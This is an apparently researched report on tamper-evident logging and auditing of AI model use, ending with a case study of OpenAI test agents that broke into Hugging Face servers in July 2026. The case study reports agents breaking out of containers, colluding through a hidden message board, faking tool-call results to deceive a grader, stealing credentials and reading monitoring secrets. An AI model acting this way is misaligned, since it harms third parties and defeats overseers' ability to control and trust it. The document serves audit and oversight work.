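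In the learning-rate example, the gateway's entry would show the engineer's sentence and the edit the model proposed, and the runtime's entry would show the command that ran. If the two entries don't match, a reviewer can investigate the mismatch. Dai and colleagues found SWE-agent's missing tool calls in much the same way.

The recorder also has to work during the run because, as Nian and colleagues point out, no one can later recreate evidence that wasn't captured.

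People can also bypass a recorder that they control. In the Brown University prototype, the training emitter is code added to the training script, so an engineer making a secretly loyal model could leave it out. It would be safer for the scheduler to record the job, and for people who don't do the training to control both the scheduler and the gateway.

### Committing to a prompt without revealing it

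A gateway that records full prompts creates a collection of company secrets and personal data. The company will want to restrict who can read it and may have to delete parts of it. Deleting an entry outright would break the hash chain, so the content has to live elsewhere. For each prompt, the company can do the following:

1. Generate a random key and a salt, which is a long random number.
2. Compute a commitment, c = H(salt, prompt), and put it in the log entry.
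3. Encrypt the prompt and the salt together with the key.
4. Store the encrypted text outside the log, and the key in a third place.

To show an auditor one prompt, the company hands over that prompt's encrypted text and key. The auditor decrypts the text, recomputes the commitment and checks that it matches the one in the log. The company can't substitute a different prompt, and the auditor learns nothing about the other prompts.

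The salt stops people from guessing short, predictable prompts, just as it does for the hashes in an inclusion proof. Suppose the log contained an unsalted hash of a prompt made up of "Fine-tune a copy of the model so that it sides with" and a name. Somebody who suspected such a request could use a laptop to hash all million combinations of 10,000 names and 100 phrasings in a few seconds, and look for a match. With a salt of 32 random bytes, they would also have to guess the salt, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

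The salt has to be secret and different for each prompt. Websites often store salts next to their users' hashed passwords. A salt stored this way makes it slower to attack many passwords at once but doesn't prevent guesses about a particular one, and a salt stored in the log entry would have the same weakness. Because salting gives identical prompts different hashes, a reviewer has to decrypt the entries to notice that somebody made the same request forty times.

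None of the three systems' published descriptions mentions salting this content. An email address or customer number in an unsalted halo-record hash would be easy to guess. *Agent Flight Recorder* hashes an event's whole content, including the results, and that is harder to guess than a single sentence. But some actions have predictable results, so the paper's claim that the short record reveals nothing about the content is too strong.

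### Deleting a prompt by destroying its key

When the company has to delete a prompt, it destroys the key and any unencrypted copies of the prompt and salt. The encrypted text becomes unreadable, but the log entry and every proof that depends on it stay valid. A forgotten backup of the key would make the text readable again.

*Agent Flight Recorder* makes destroying keys harder than it needs to be. It computes a key for each epoch from one master secret, and a key for each event from the epoch's key. This works well for disclosure, because an auditor who receives the keys for three events can't compute any others. But destroying an event's key has no effect if the company can recompute it from the epoch's key. *Agent Flight Recorder* therefore requires the company to destroy or replace the epoch's key as well. Even that isn't enough if the company keeps the master secret, from which it can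 recompute the epoch's key. Independent random keys avoid the problem, and at 32 bytes each, a million of them take up only 32 megabytes.

After a deletion, the auditor can still see that a request existed and when the company logged it. The requester, model version and amount of compute also remain if the company kept them outside the encrypted text. In the fine-tuning example, with those details the auditor could still tell that a senior executive had used 60,000 GPU-hours without an approved project, but not what the executive had asked for.

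Destroying the salt also means that if an employee later came forward with a copy of the deleted prompt, the auditor couldn't check it against the commitment. An unsalted hash would allow that check, but would also let everyone else keep testing guesses at a prompt the company was supposed to have deleted.

An executive could abuse key deletion by ordering staff to destroy the key to an incriminating prompt and calling it a privacy measure. The company should therefore log each deletion as a separate event, with the reason and the approver, and block deletions during an investigation. It could also split a second copy of each key between the auditor and a regulator, so that they could recover the prompt only by combining their halves. A deletion would then be final only once the auditor or the regulator had also destroyed its half.

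## Checking that every model call was logged

An intact log leaves three questions open. Did the model named in an entry produce the reply recorded there? Was the approved logging software running? And did anybody use a model without creating an entry at all? An auditor needs different evidence for each:

| Question | Evidence | State of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Did the named model produce this reply? | A repeat of the calculation, or a proof of it | Research, with free software for some of it |
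| Was the approved logger running? | A statement signed by the hardware (attestation) | In commercial use, mainly to protect customers' data |
| Did any calls go unlogged? | Separate records of computing, network traffic and access to weights | Ordinary record-keeping; methods that account for all computing power are research |

### Proving which model answered

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, take up the first question for customers who pay for a large model and suspect that the provider sometimes substitutes a cheaper one. Their method, published in February 2026, keeps the weights secret from the customer:

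1. The provider publishes a hash of the model, which commits it to one set of weights.
2. For every request, the server records the model's logits, the scores it gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it picks one. The customer receives a hash of these scores with the reply.
3. An auditor sends questions that look like any customer's, and asks for a proof only after the reply arrives.
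4. The provider recomputes the scores with the published model and proves how far they are from the recorded ones.

The scores don't match exactly even when the provider is honest. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum, and the order depends on how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies, even though the model always picked the highest-scoring token.

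Guo and colleagues make the published model follow the server's token choices, so that one early difference doesn't lead to two unrelated texts. They then compare the probabilities that the model and the server gave each token. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, these differed by more than 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens in honest runs. This rose to 1.7% when the server used less precise arithmetic, and to 11% when it used the 8-billion-parameter version instead. The auditor flags a reply if the probabilities differ for too many of its tokens.

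They tested four open models on 1,500 maths and general-knowledge questions. The ranges below cover three sets of questions:

| Claimed model | Caught when arithmetic was less precise | Caught when the model was smaller | Slowdown from recording | Time to prove one reply, compared with producing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% | 0.3% | 400 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% | 0.3% | 400 times |
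| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0–5.0% | Not tested | 0.9% | 900 times |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3.0–10.3% | Not tested | 1.0% | 800 times |

Catching 1% of bad replies is enough for this purpose, because a provider saves little money unless it cheats often. If it cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of those, each audit has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance. Guo and colleagues estimate that the check wrongly flags fewer than one honest reply in 100,000. They extrapolated this figure, because they tested only a few thousand requests and saw no false alarms.

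According to its abstract, the paper's method allows auditing without trusted hardware, but the prototype computed its proofs inside a protected area of an Intel processor. Purely mathematical proofs would avoid the need for such hardware, but they are still slow. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that the most efficient earlier system takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a calculation as a server takes to process the text. Song's design checks random samples of the calculation, and still needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof about a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

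### The same check inside one company

Guo and colleagues assume that the cheater wants to save money, and exclude attacks that cost extra. An insider who wants a secretly loyal model would be willing to pay extra, and may need only one dishonest request. Random audits are good at catching repeated substitution but would almost certainly miss a single case.

Guo and colleagues swapped in models less than half the size of the originals, and the smaller models' scores are plainly different. An insider would probably use a fine-tuned copy of the same model instead. If the copy's loyalty affects only a narrow set of requests, its scores on most requests might be almost identical to the original's, and the check could easily miss it.

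A company would also need to change the procedure. The auditor should pick real requests from the log, because test questions can't show which model answered an executive's earlier request. For this to work, the hash of the scores has to go into the log entry when the server replies. The company also needs a registered hash for every version its staff use, including helpful-only versions and fine-tuned copies.

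The proofs would be a heavier burden for a company's internal use than for a provider with billions of customer requests. If a company's staff and agents make a million requests a day, 3,000 proofs that each take 400 times as long as the original request would need as much running time as 1.2 million ordinary requests, though the proofs would run on general-purpose processors instead of GPUs.

Storage is easier to manage. Guo and colleagues estimate that even the largest open models need only about 1 KB of recorded data per token. The server can keep only the highest-ranked tokens, 20 in their tests, instead of scores for the whole vocabulary, which often exceeds 100,000 tokens. At that rate, ten billion tokens would take 10 TB, which fits on one large hard drive. The plain text, at about 4 bytes per token, would take 40 GB.

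In the original design, the provider can delete the recorded numbers if no customer asks for an audit within a set time. A company worried about insiders should keep the text for many years, like the rest of the log, but could reasonably delete the numbers after a few months.

### Running the request again

An auditor whom the company trusts with the weights can run the request again instead of relying on a proof. Karvonen and colleagues make this practical by recording the seed, the number that determines the model's random choices between likely tokens. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched the original output when the same seed was used. A seed takes a few bytes per request, so the server doesn't have to store any scores.

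The auditor gives the model the whole recorded exchange at once and compares each recorded token with the one the model would have picked. This is several times faster than generating the reply, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.

Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original. It worked less well when the auditor had to allow for different hardware, and with one of the three models it couldn't reliably detect the smallest changes, such as slightly more random token choices. The auditor should therefore use the same kind of machine as the server.

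In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) apply this idea inside one company. They consider an intruder who controls a model server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. The gateway logs each input, reply, seed and model version, and an isolated server re-runs a random selection that the intruder can't predict. The researchers estimate that this would slow the theft at least 200-fold.

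A follow-up paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), describes a test the company can run after every reply without false alarms accumulating. Some very slow leaks still went undetected for 250 replies. These leaks could carry a small secret such as a password, but would take far too long to carry a whole model.

Re-running requests also finds software faults, so a company has a reason to do it even if it trusts its staff. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that worsened its models' replies for weeks before anyone noticed. An Anthropic employee co-wrote both 2025 papers. Rinberg and colleagues also thank someone for insights from implementing their scheme "in real-world settings", but they don't say where.

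Rinberg and colleagues assume that the log holds every message and that the network blocks any reply without a matching request. Re-running requests can't test that assumption, because an auditor can only re-run those in the log.

### Attestation and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Attestation lets one computer check which software another is running. It works roughly like this:

1. The maker builds a secret key into a chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
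2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes each program before running it. These hashes are called measurements.
3. Another computer, which wants to send data, asks for the measurements, and the chip signs them with its secret key.
4. That computer checks the signature and certificate, and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, it sends the data, encrypted so that only the machine it has just checked can read it.

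Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs when they need a larger model than the device can run. A device sends its request only to servers whose software measurements match a release in a public, append-only log, similar to the logs for website certificates. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it so that researchers can examine it. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced tools to help them. The servers have no remote login for administrators, and nobody can load new programs onto them while they are running.

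Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging and delete each request after answering it, and attestation lets a phone confirm that they run the software built to do this. An AI company could use the same method to show that a logger is present, by including the logger in the approved software and letting outsiders see its measurement.

Apple's arrangement works because the phones do not connect to unapproved servers. An AI company could get a similar effect by keeping its weights encrypted and having a separate key server release the decryption key only to machines whose measurements include the logger. A machine without the logger could not run the model. This would not stop insiders who already have an unencrypted copy from running it unlogged. It would also fail if one executive could give orders to whoever runs the key server.

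### What the hardware maker must be trusted for

Attestation is only as reliable as the chip that produces it. According to Song, users have to trust the chip maker's root keys, its firmware (the chip's built-in software), and its protection against side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing or power use. Someone with a root key could certify that a fake chip is running the approved logger when it is running something else.

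How much this matters for catching insiders depends on who makes the chips. NVIDIA and Intel have no obvious reason to help an AI company's executive hide a request, so their signatures are useful evidence. Their attestation services are already available, and the security firm CENSUS used them to test machines with NVIDIA's H100 chips in Google's cloud.

Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so in principle an order from its executives could affect all three. Its public log makes such interference harder to hide. Apple also takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre. Google has a similar system based on its own AI chips, and would have the same conflict of interest if it used that system to log its own staff's model calls.

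Attestation also doesn't show that the approved software works properly. A logger that drops entries when it is overloaded will still have the correct measurement.

Each software update changes the measurements, so someone has to approve the new ones. An executive who could secretly approve a version without the logger could bypass the check. Sending an outside witness every change to the approved list would at least leave evidence of such an approval.

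The overhead of running a model in protected mode, which Guo and colleagues put at about 20% on an H100, may also be an obstacle. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that the main barrier is getting companies to adopt the necessary hardware and procedures.

### Comparing the log with other records

Attestation covers only the machines that somebody checks. To find calls that ran elsewhere, an auditor has to compare the log with records that the logging system didn't produce. This is called reconciliation, and accountants do much the same when they check a company's books against its bank statements. Three kinds of record are especially useful:

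| Record | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator use: which job had which processors, and how busy they were | Hours of work with no logged requests | One extra call on a busy server |
| Network traffic to and from model servers | A connection with no matching log entry | A call that someone makes on the server itself |
| Weight access: each time a machine loads or decrypts a model | A model running where none should be | Extra calls to a model that is already running |

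Suppose the weight-access record shows that a machine loaded the helpful-only model at 02:10. The accelerator record shows that the machine's processors were busy until 04:40, but the log has no requests from it. The auditor now has a machine, a time and probably an account to ask about, but can't tell from these records what anyone asked the model.

The same comparison can also help detect fake entries, since a request logged at a time when no processor was working may have been invented.

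Many mismatches will have innocent causes, such as cancelled requests, automatic retries, and clocks that differ by a few seconds. Servers also process many requests together, so it is impossible to tell exactly how much processor time each one took. Much of this confusion would disappear if every request had a random identification number that both the gateway and the network equipment recorded.

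Different teams should keep the log, the scheduler's records and the network records. If one administrator can edit all three, their agreement is very little evidence that every model call was logged.

### How many calls to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of calls is missing from the log. An auditor picks *n* calls at random from another record and looks for each one in the log. The chance of finding at least one gap is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For 3,000 calls, this gives:

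| Calls missing from the log | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 1 in a million | 0.3% |

The auditor has to pick the calls to check from the other record, because a sample picked from the log can't include calls that were never logged.

At a million calls a day, the last row of the table means one hidden call per day. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to check 950,000 of that day's calls. A program can match a million identification numbers in seconds, so a company should compare all of them and use samples only when each check takes a lot of time or computation, such as when a person has to read the request or a machine has to run it again. Even a full comparison won't find a call that is missing from both records.

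### Accounting for all the computing power

Researchers studying how countries could verify AI treaties have proposed a broader kind of reconciliation, called compute accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an inspector estimating how much computing power a data centre used and checking that declared work accounts for nearly all of it. If it does, too little is left over for a large secret project. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a developer could use the same reasoning to prove that it hasn't trained a model above a certain size.

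Compute accounting, which compares the computation a developer declares with what its chips performed, is still at the research stage, and its estimates are rough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. A third of the work would then look unexplained, even though the developer had hidden nothing. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), compute accounting would require meters on the chips. Other researchers hope to use sensors outside the chips.

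Small projects are also hard to detect from total compute use. A company with 100,000 GPUs has 72 million GPU-hours available in a 30-day month. A secret fine-tuning job of 60,000 GPU-hours would be about 0.08% of that, far too little to stand out. Matching each job to an approved request is much more likely to reveal it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an outside sensor that might help with such jobs. It measures the electric current flowing into a GPU, which varies with the type of work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, answering requests or training. Kimpson treated training as prohibited and the rest as permitted, and fitted a detector to the permitted work alone. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised it in five different ways. When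 training alternated with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 training episodes, typically within about three seconds.

Because Kimpson counted answering requests as permitted, the sensor can't detect unlogged prompts. It could still reveal that someone is fine-tuning a model on servers meant only for answering requests. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records the permitted work, the detector may later treat training as normal and raise no alarm. The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 sensors would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

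## What agent records showed after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff at both companies had to work out what had happened from records, and OpenAI also let in outside researchers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

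OpenAI had given the agents problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) that measures how well an agent can exploit software flaws. The instructions told each agent to use only one particular flaw. Many of the problems could not be solved that way, and agents that got one of these often started looking for ways to cheat. Nobody had ordered an attack, and a reviewer who read only what people had typed would have seen a routine test. The strategy of concentrating on human instructions would therefore have failed here.

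### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected the break-in about a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its alert system, which uses a language model to separate real signals from noise, had linked several suspicious events. OpenAI had noticed its agents misbehaving much earlier, but not that they had reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, and the other two accounts give this sequence:

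| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages through a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After the software store crashes, responders find signs that someone has taken administrator control of it |
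| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11 July | Agents read private files from a Hugging Face server and later run commands on it |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its findings with Hugging Face's |
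| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software store and the account where the agents had stored the files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes the request to replace the credentials as how OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

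### What each investigator could read

The investigators had different records, and none of them had everything:

| Investigator | Main records | What these records showed best |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own server logs, and some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had taken over | What the agents did on its servers |
| OpenAI | Agent transcripts, messages between agents, records of network requests, security alerts | How activity inside OpenAI led to activity outside it |
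| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board | Why the agents acted, and how they worked together |
| A threat-intelligence team | Files that agents had left in two public repositories | When the agents uploaded those files |

A transcript here is the record of one agent's run, including its written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the agents discovered that they could leave messages as folder names in the software store, which they used as an improvised message board.

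Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, where they questioned nine of its researchers. They could request data but couldn't look through OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

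OpenAI also decided which dates the researchers could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The formal limits were slightly wider, starting on 26 June, but the researchers saw only one transcript from before 6 July. For the rest of that earlier period, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing.

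### Why the counts and dates differ

On 16 July, Hugging Face said that it had analysed the "full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. It made a more modest claim in its more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. According to the summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company had reconstructed about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover" and had retrieved only "some of the agent logs" from the outside machine.

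Both statements could be true if "full" meant everything Hugging Face had at the time, but the number isn't a total for the attack. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives a precise count of 17,613 recovered actions, which isn't a total either.

The "five days" in some accounts are calendar dates. The recovered actions span about 108 hours, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems to between 11 and 13 July. Most of the difference arises because Hugging Face began counting when the agents were still on the outside machine that they later used as a base for the attack.

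This doesn't quite explain the first few hours. According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents first ran code on that machine at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, six hours after the first action Hugging Face recovered. The recovered logs also contained attempted solutions that agents submitted to a testing service on the machine, so the earliest entries may be submissions made before any had given the agents control.

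The count of attackers also depends on which records are available. Hugging Face's summary refers to a single attacker, "the agent". The message board and transcripts showed that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. When hundreds of agents send their commands through one machine, the victim may have no way to count them.

### How the investigators searched the material

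The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI copied about 20 million files and folders from the relevant part of the software store, and about 1.2 million of these had names beginning with "zz", a prefix the agents put on their messages. Most of those were fragments of larger files. After reassembling them, Wijk and colleagues identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and estimated that the remaining fragments held a few thousand more.

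OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that contained signs of the intrusion, such as the names of the flaws that agents had exploited. The researchers complained in a draft that this left gaps, so OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. This second search produced 1,196 transcripts, many of which were already in the first set.

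Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. The researchers used about $400,000 of computing over the six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, though the total also covered the messages and some experiments. At that price, a company could afford to examine suspicious runs this closely but not every run by tens of thousands of agents.

One AI reader missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, when an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

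These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers never found it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They could have reduced this risk by having a different developer's model repeat part of the analysis, but that would have meant giving OpenAI's transcripts to an outsider or running an openly available model inside OpenAI.

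Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with commercial models, but their safeguards rejected the request because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, another developer's openly available model, on its own servers, and finished in hours a job that it says would usually take days. Using its own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The model deciphered most but not all of the material that the agents had encrypted.

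To find out how much they were missing, Wijk and his colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of it. A sample of 100 leaves an uncertainty of a few percentage points. Like any comparison of two sets of records, this check misses whatever is absent from both, such as an agent that never mentioned the board.

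### What a second party's records confirmed

The match on 20 July is the best evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. Hugging Face had replaced the credentials and found the third-company account before OpenAI asked about them, so neither company could have adjusted its records to fit the other's.

Hugging Face's account and the agents' records also match on when the attack ended and which day was busiest. Hugging Face says it cut off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents discovering at about that time that their credentials no longer worked. Hugging Face's replay shows a spike on 11 July, the same day that traffic on the message board peaked.

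SC Media's *Dead drops in public* gives a third set of times, from the threat-intelligence team. The team's monitoring had automatically catalogued 544 items in two public repositories that the agents used for storage, and had recorded when each was uploaded. The first upload was at 17:01 UTC on 11 July, about an hour after OpenAI says an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. The last was at 01:38 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the main coordinators, suddenly stopped at about 01:30, and they don't know why. The time of the last upload supports their estimate, though the agents also used other storage and some continued into the next day.

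The two companies' later reports confirm each other less strongly on technical details, because by August the companies had been working together for weeks. The METR and Redwood researchers also relied on both companies' timelines for some details of the break-in. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped check OpenAI's findings, as OpenAI (2026) explained in an update to its first announcement, but it was advising OpenAI and its lawyers, so it was less independent than Hugging Face.

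The reports disagree on some details, even though they draw on much the same records. OpenAI says an agent shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 UTC on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues describe what seems to be the same discovery, at about 09:40, but say the agent found two. This difference matters little for the overall story.

Confirming that something didn't happen is also harder. Hugging Face found no sign that agents had copied its databases in bulk. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this finding covers only the logs the company reviewed and doesn't prove that nothing left its systems.

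### What only the transcripts could show

Records of commands can show what an attacker took, but often not why. In July, Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, and OpenAI gave a similar explanation in August. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic grader worked. Many agents already had a way to generate the codes that would count as correct answers, but they wrongly believed the grader would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the codes.

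This explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that already had the answers kept going. It still depends on the agents' written reasoning and on summaries by AI readers. Hugging Face's server logs can't settle the question because an agent looking for answers might download the same files as one looking for information about the grader.

The transcripts also show that agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. The figure of 700 participants likewise comes from OpenAI's records, as classified by the AI readers. No outside party has a record that could confirm it.

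At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain tool calls that agents had faked to test ways of deceiving the grader. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The agent had broken out of its container (the restricted environment it was supposed to stay in) and replaced part of the software that ran its commands, so it could display one command while running another.

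OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it saw affected the logs its graders or monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the faked results in the transcripts, unless OpenAI meant only that agents hadn't changed entries after the system recorded them. The faked calls that Wijk and colleagues found were all small and obvious tests. They looked for subtler faked calls and found none, but couldn't rule them out.

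### What tamper-evident logs would have changed

Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's technical report describes any of the logs as tamper-evident. In discussing whether their records were intact, the METR and Redwood researchers mention their own search for signs of changes and OpenAI's assurance that it had removed nothing from the transcripts. They had no check value from July to compare the transcripts with.

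Such a value would have helped the researchers most in checking OpenAI itself. If OpenAI had given an outside witness a checkpoint every hour, the researchers could have confirmed that nobody at the company had edited a transcript between the attack and their arrival on 29 July. If the checkpoints had covered every ExploitGym run, they would also have known how many transcripts existed and could have asked for a random sample of the ones that OpenAI's search had left out.

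Nothing suggests that OpenAI altered or withheld a transcript, and it gave the researchers more data when they asked. But another company might be less cooperative, especially if the records implicated its executives instead of a research model.

Checkpoints could also have shown whether agents deleted or changed earlier messages on the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the computers that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed messages by then, because they saw several agents try and none succeed, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. A checkpoint from 18 July would have exposed any later change to the messages already on the board, although OpenAI would first have needed an append-only record of what agents wrote to the software store.

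The agents' access on 19 July is another reason to keep check values outside the company. OpenAI says they read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with the monitoring or its records. Hugging Face faced a similar danger because agents had gained administrator access to some of its systems too. Its disclosure doesn't discuss whether they could have changed the server logs.

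A hash chain would not have exposed the faked tool calls, because they were already false when they were logged. Comparing the model's output with a record kept by the software that runs its commands would not have been enough either, because agents had replaced part of that software. The record used for comparison has to come from somewhere the agent can't reach even after it breaks out of its container. The transcripts did include the set-up for each fake, so reviewers who find that step at least know which later calls to distrust.

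### What needed fuller records or earlier reading

Most of the transcripts were missing some of the agents' activity. One cause was that the agents' containers sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the most recent entries. Sending each entry to a separate server as it was recorded would have preserved them. A hash chain stored with the transcript might have been reset too, and would then have passed every check despite the missing entries.

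The transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers that it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the researchers had to estimate them. They checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. A timestamp takes up a few bytes, so leaving them out saved almost no storage and made the transcripts much harder to compare with other companies' logs.

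Reading the records earlier could have helped more than better storage or stronger cryptography. The sighting in May came more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and the alert on 27 June came two weeks before. By the time responders closed that alert, they knew that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the software store to post messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

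The investigation on 5 July was an even better opportunity. Responders took the software store offline, removed the shared credentials and blocked the flaw that agents had used. But OpenAI says the incident response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. The tests resumed two days later, and by 8 July agents had built a new message board.

OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate in hindsight, so the monitoring might do worse against a different-looking attack.

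Discovery was reportedly even slower in a case involving an Australian Medicare portal. The access happened in June 2026, OpenAI discovered it in August, and notification followed in September. A tamper-evident log could have shown in August that nobody had changed the June entries, but it wouldn't have made anyone read them sooner or sped up notification.

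## How Anthropic and OpenAI record and review internal use

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, so better records alone might not have prevented the attack. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about how they watch their own use of AI. Much of it concerns live monitoring, which reveals little about the stored log because a monitor can read an entire session without saving any of it.

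### What OpenAI monitors

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its staff use. In standard set-ups, according to IT Brief UK, the monitor receives the full conversation, including the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the model's reasoning, and every tool call with its output. An auditor with a log of all this could answer most questions about what happened. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mostly in custom or local set-ups.

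That figure is less reassuring about insider misuse, because an insider can often choose which set-up to use. At a million requests a day, 0.1% would be a thousand, so someone who wants to avoid attention could still make many requests.

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported on their own, along with others. In the forum thread *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter questioned whether this tests what the monitor misses. The objection is fair, because employees report behaviour they notice, and somebody who is misusing a model won't report it.

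OpenAI monitored less of its other internal work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. It adds that OpenAI had not monitored every training run or other use that involved tools. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, one of the models in the July attack. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring whenever anyone uses Astra, a newer model, with tools.

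In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and read the whole sequence of actions. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The alert may take 30 minutes to arrive, so an hour could pass between detection and a pause. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

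The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. An executive who has permission to fine-tune models and asks for a copy loyal to one person might do none of these. OpenAI built the system mainly to catch misbehaving models, so it will detect a person's misconduct only when it resembles a model's.

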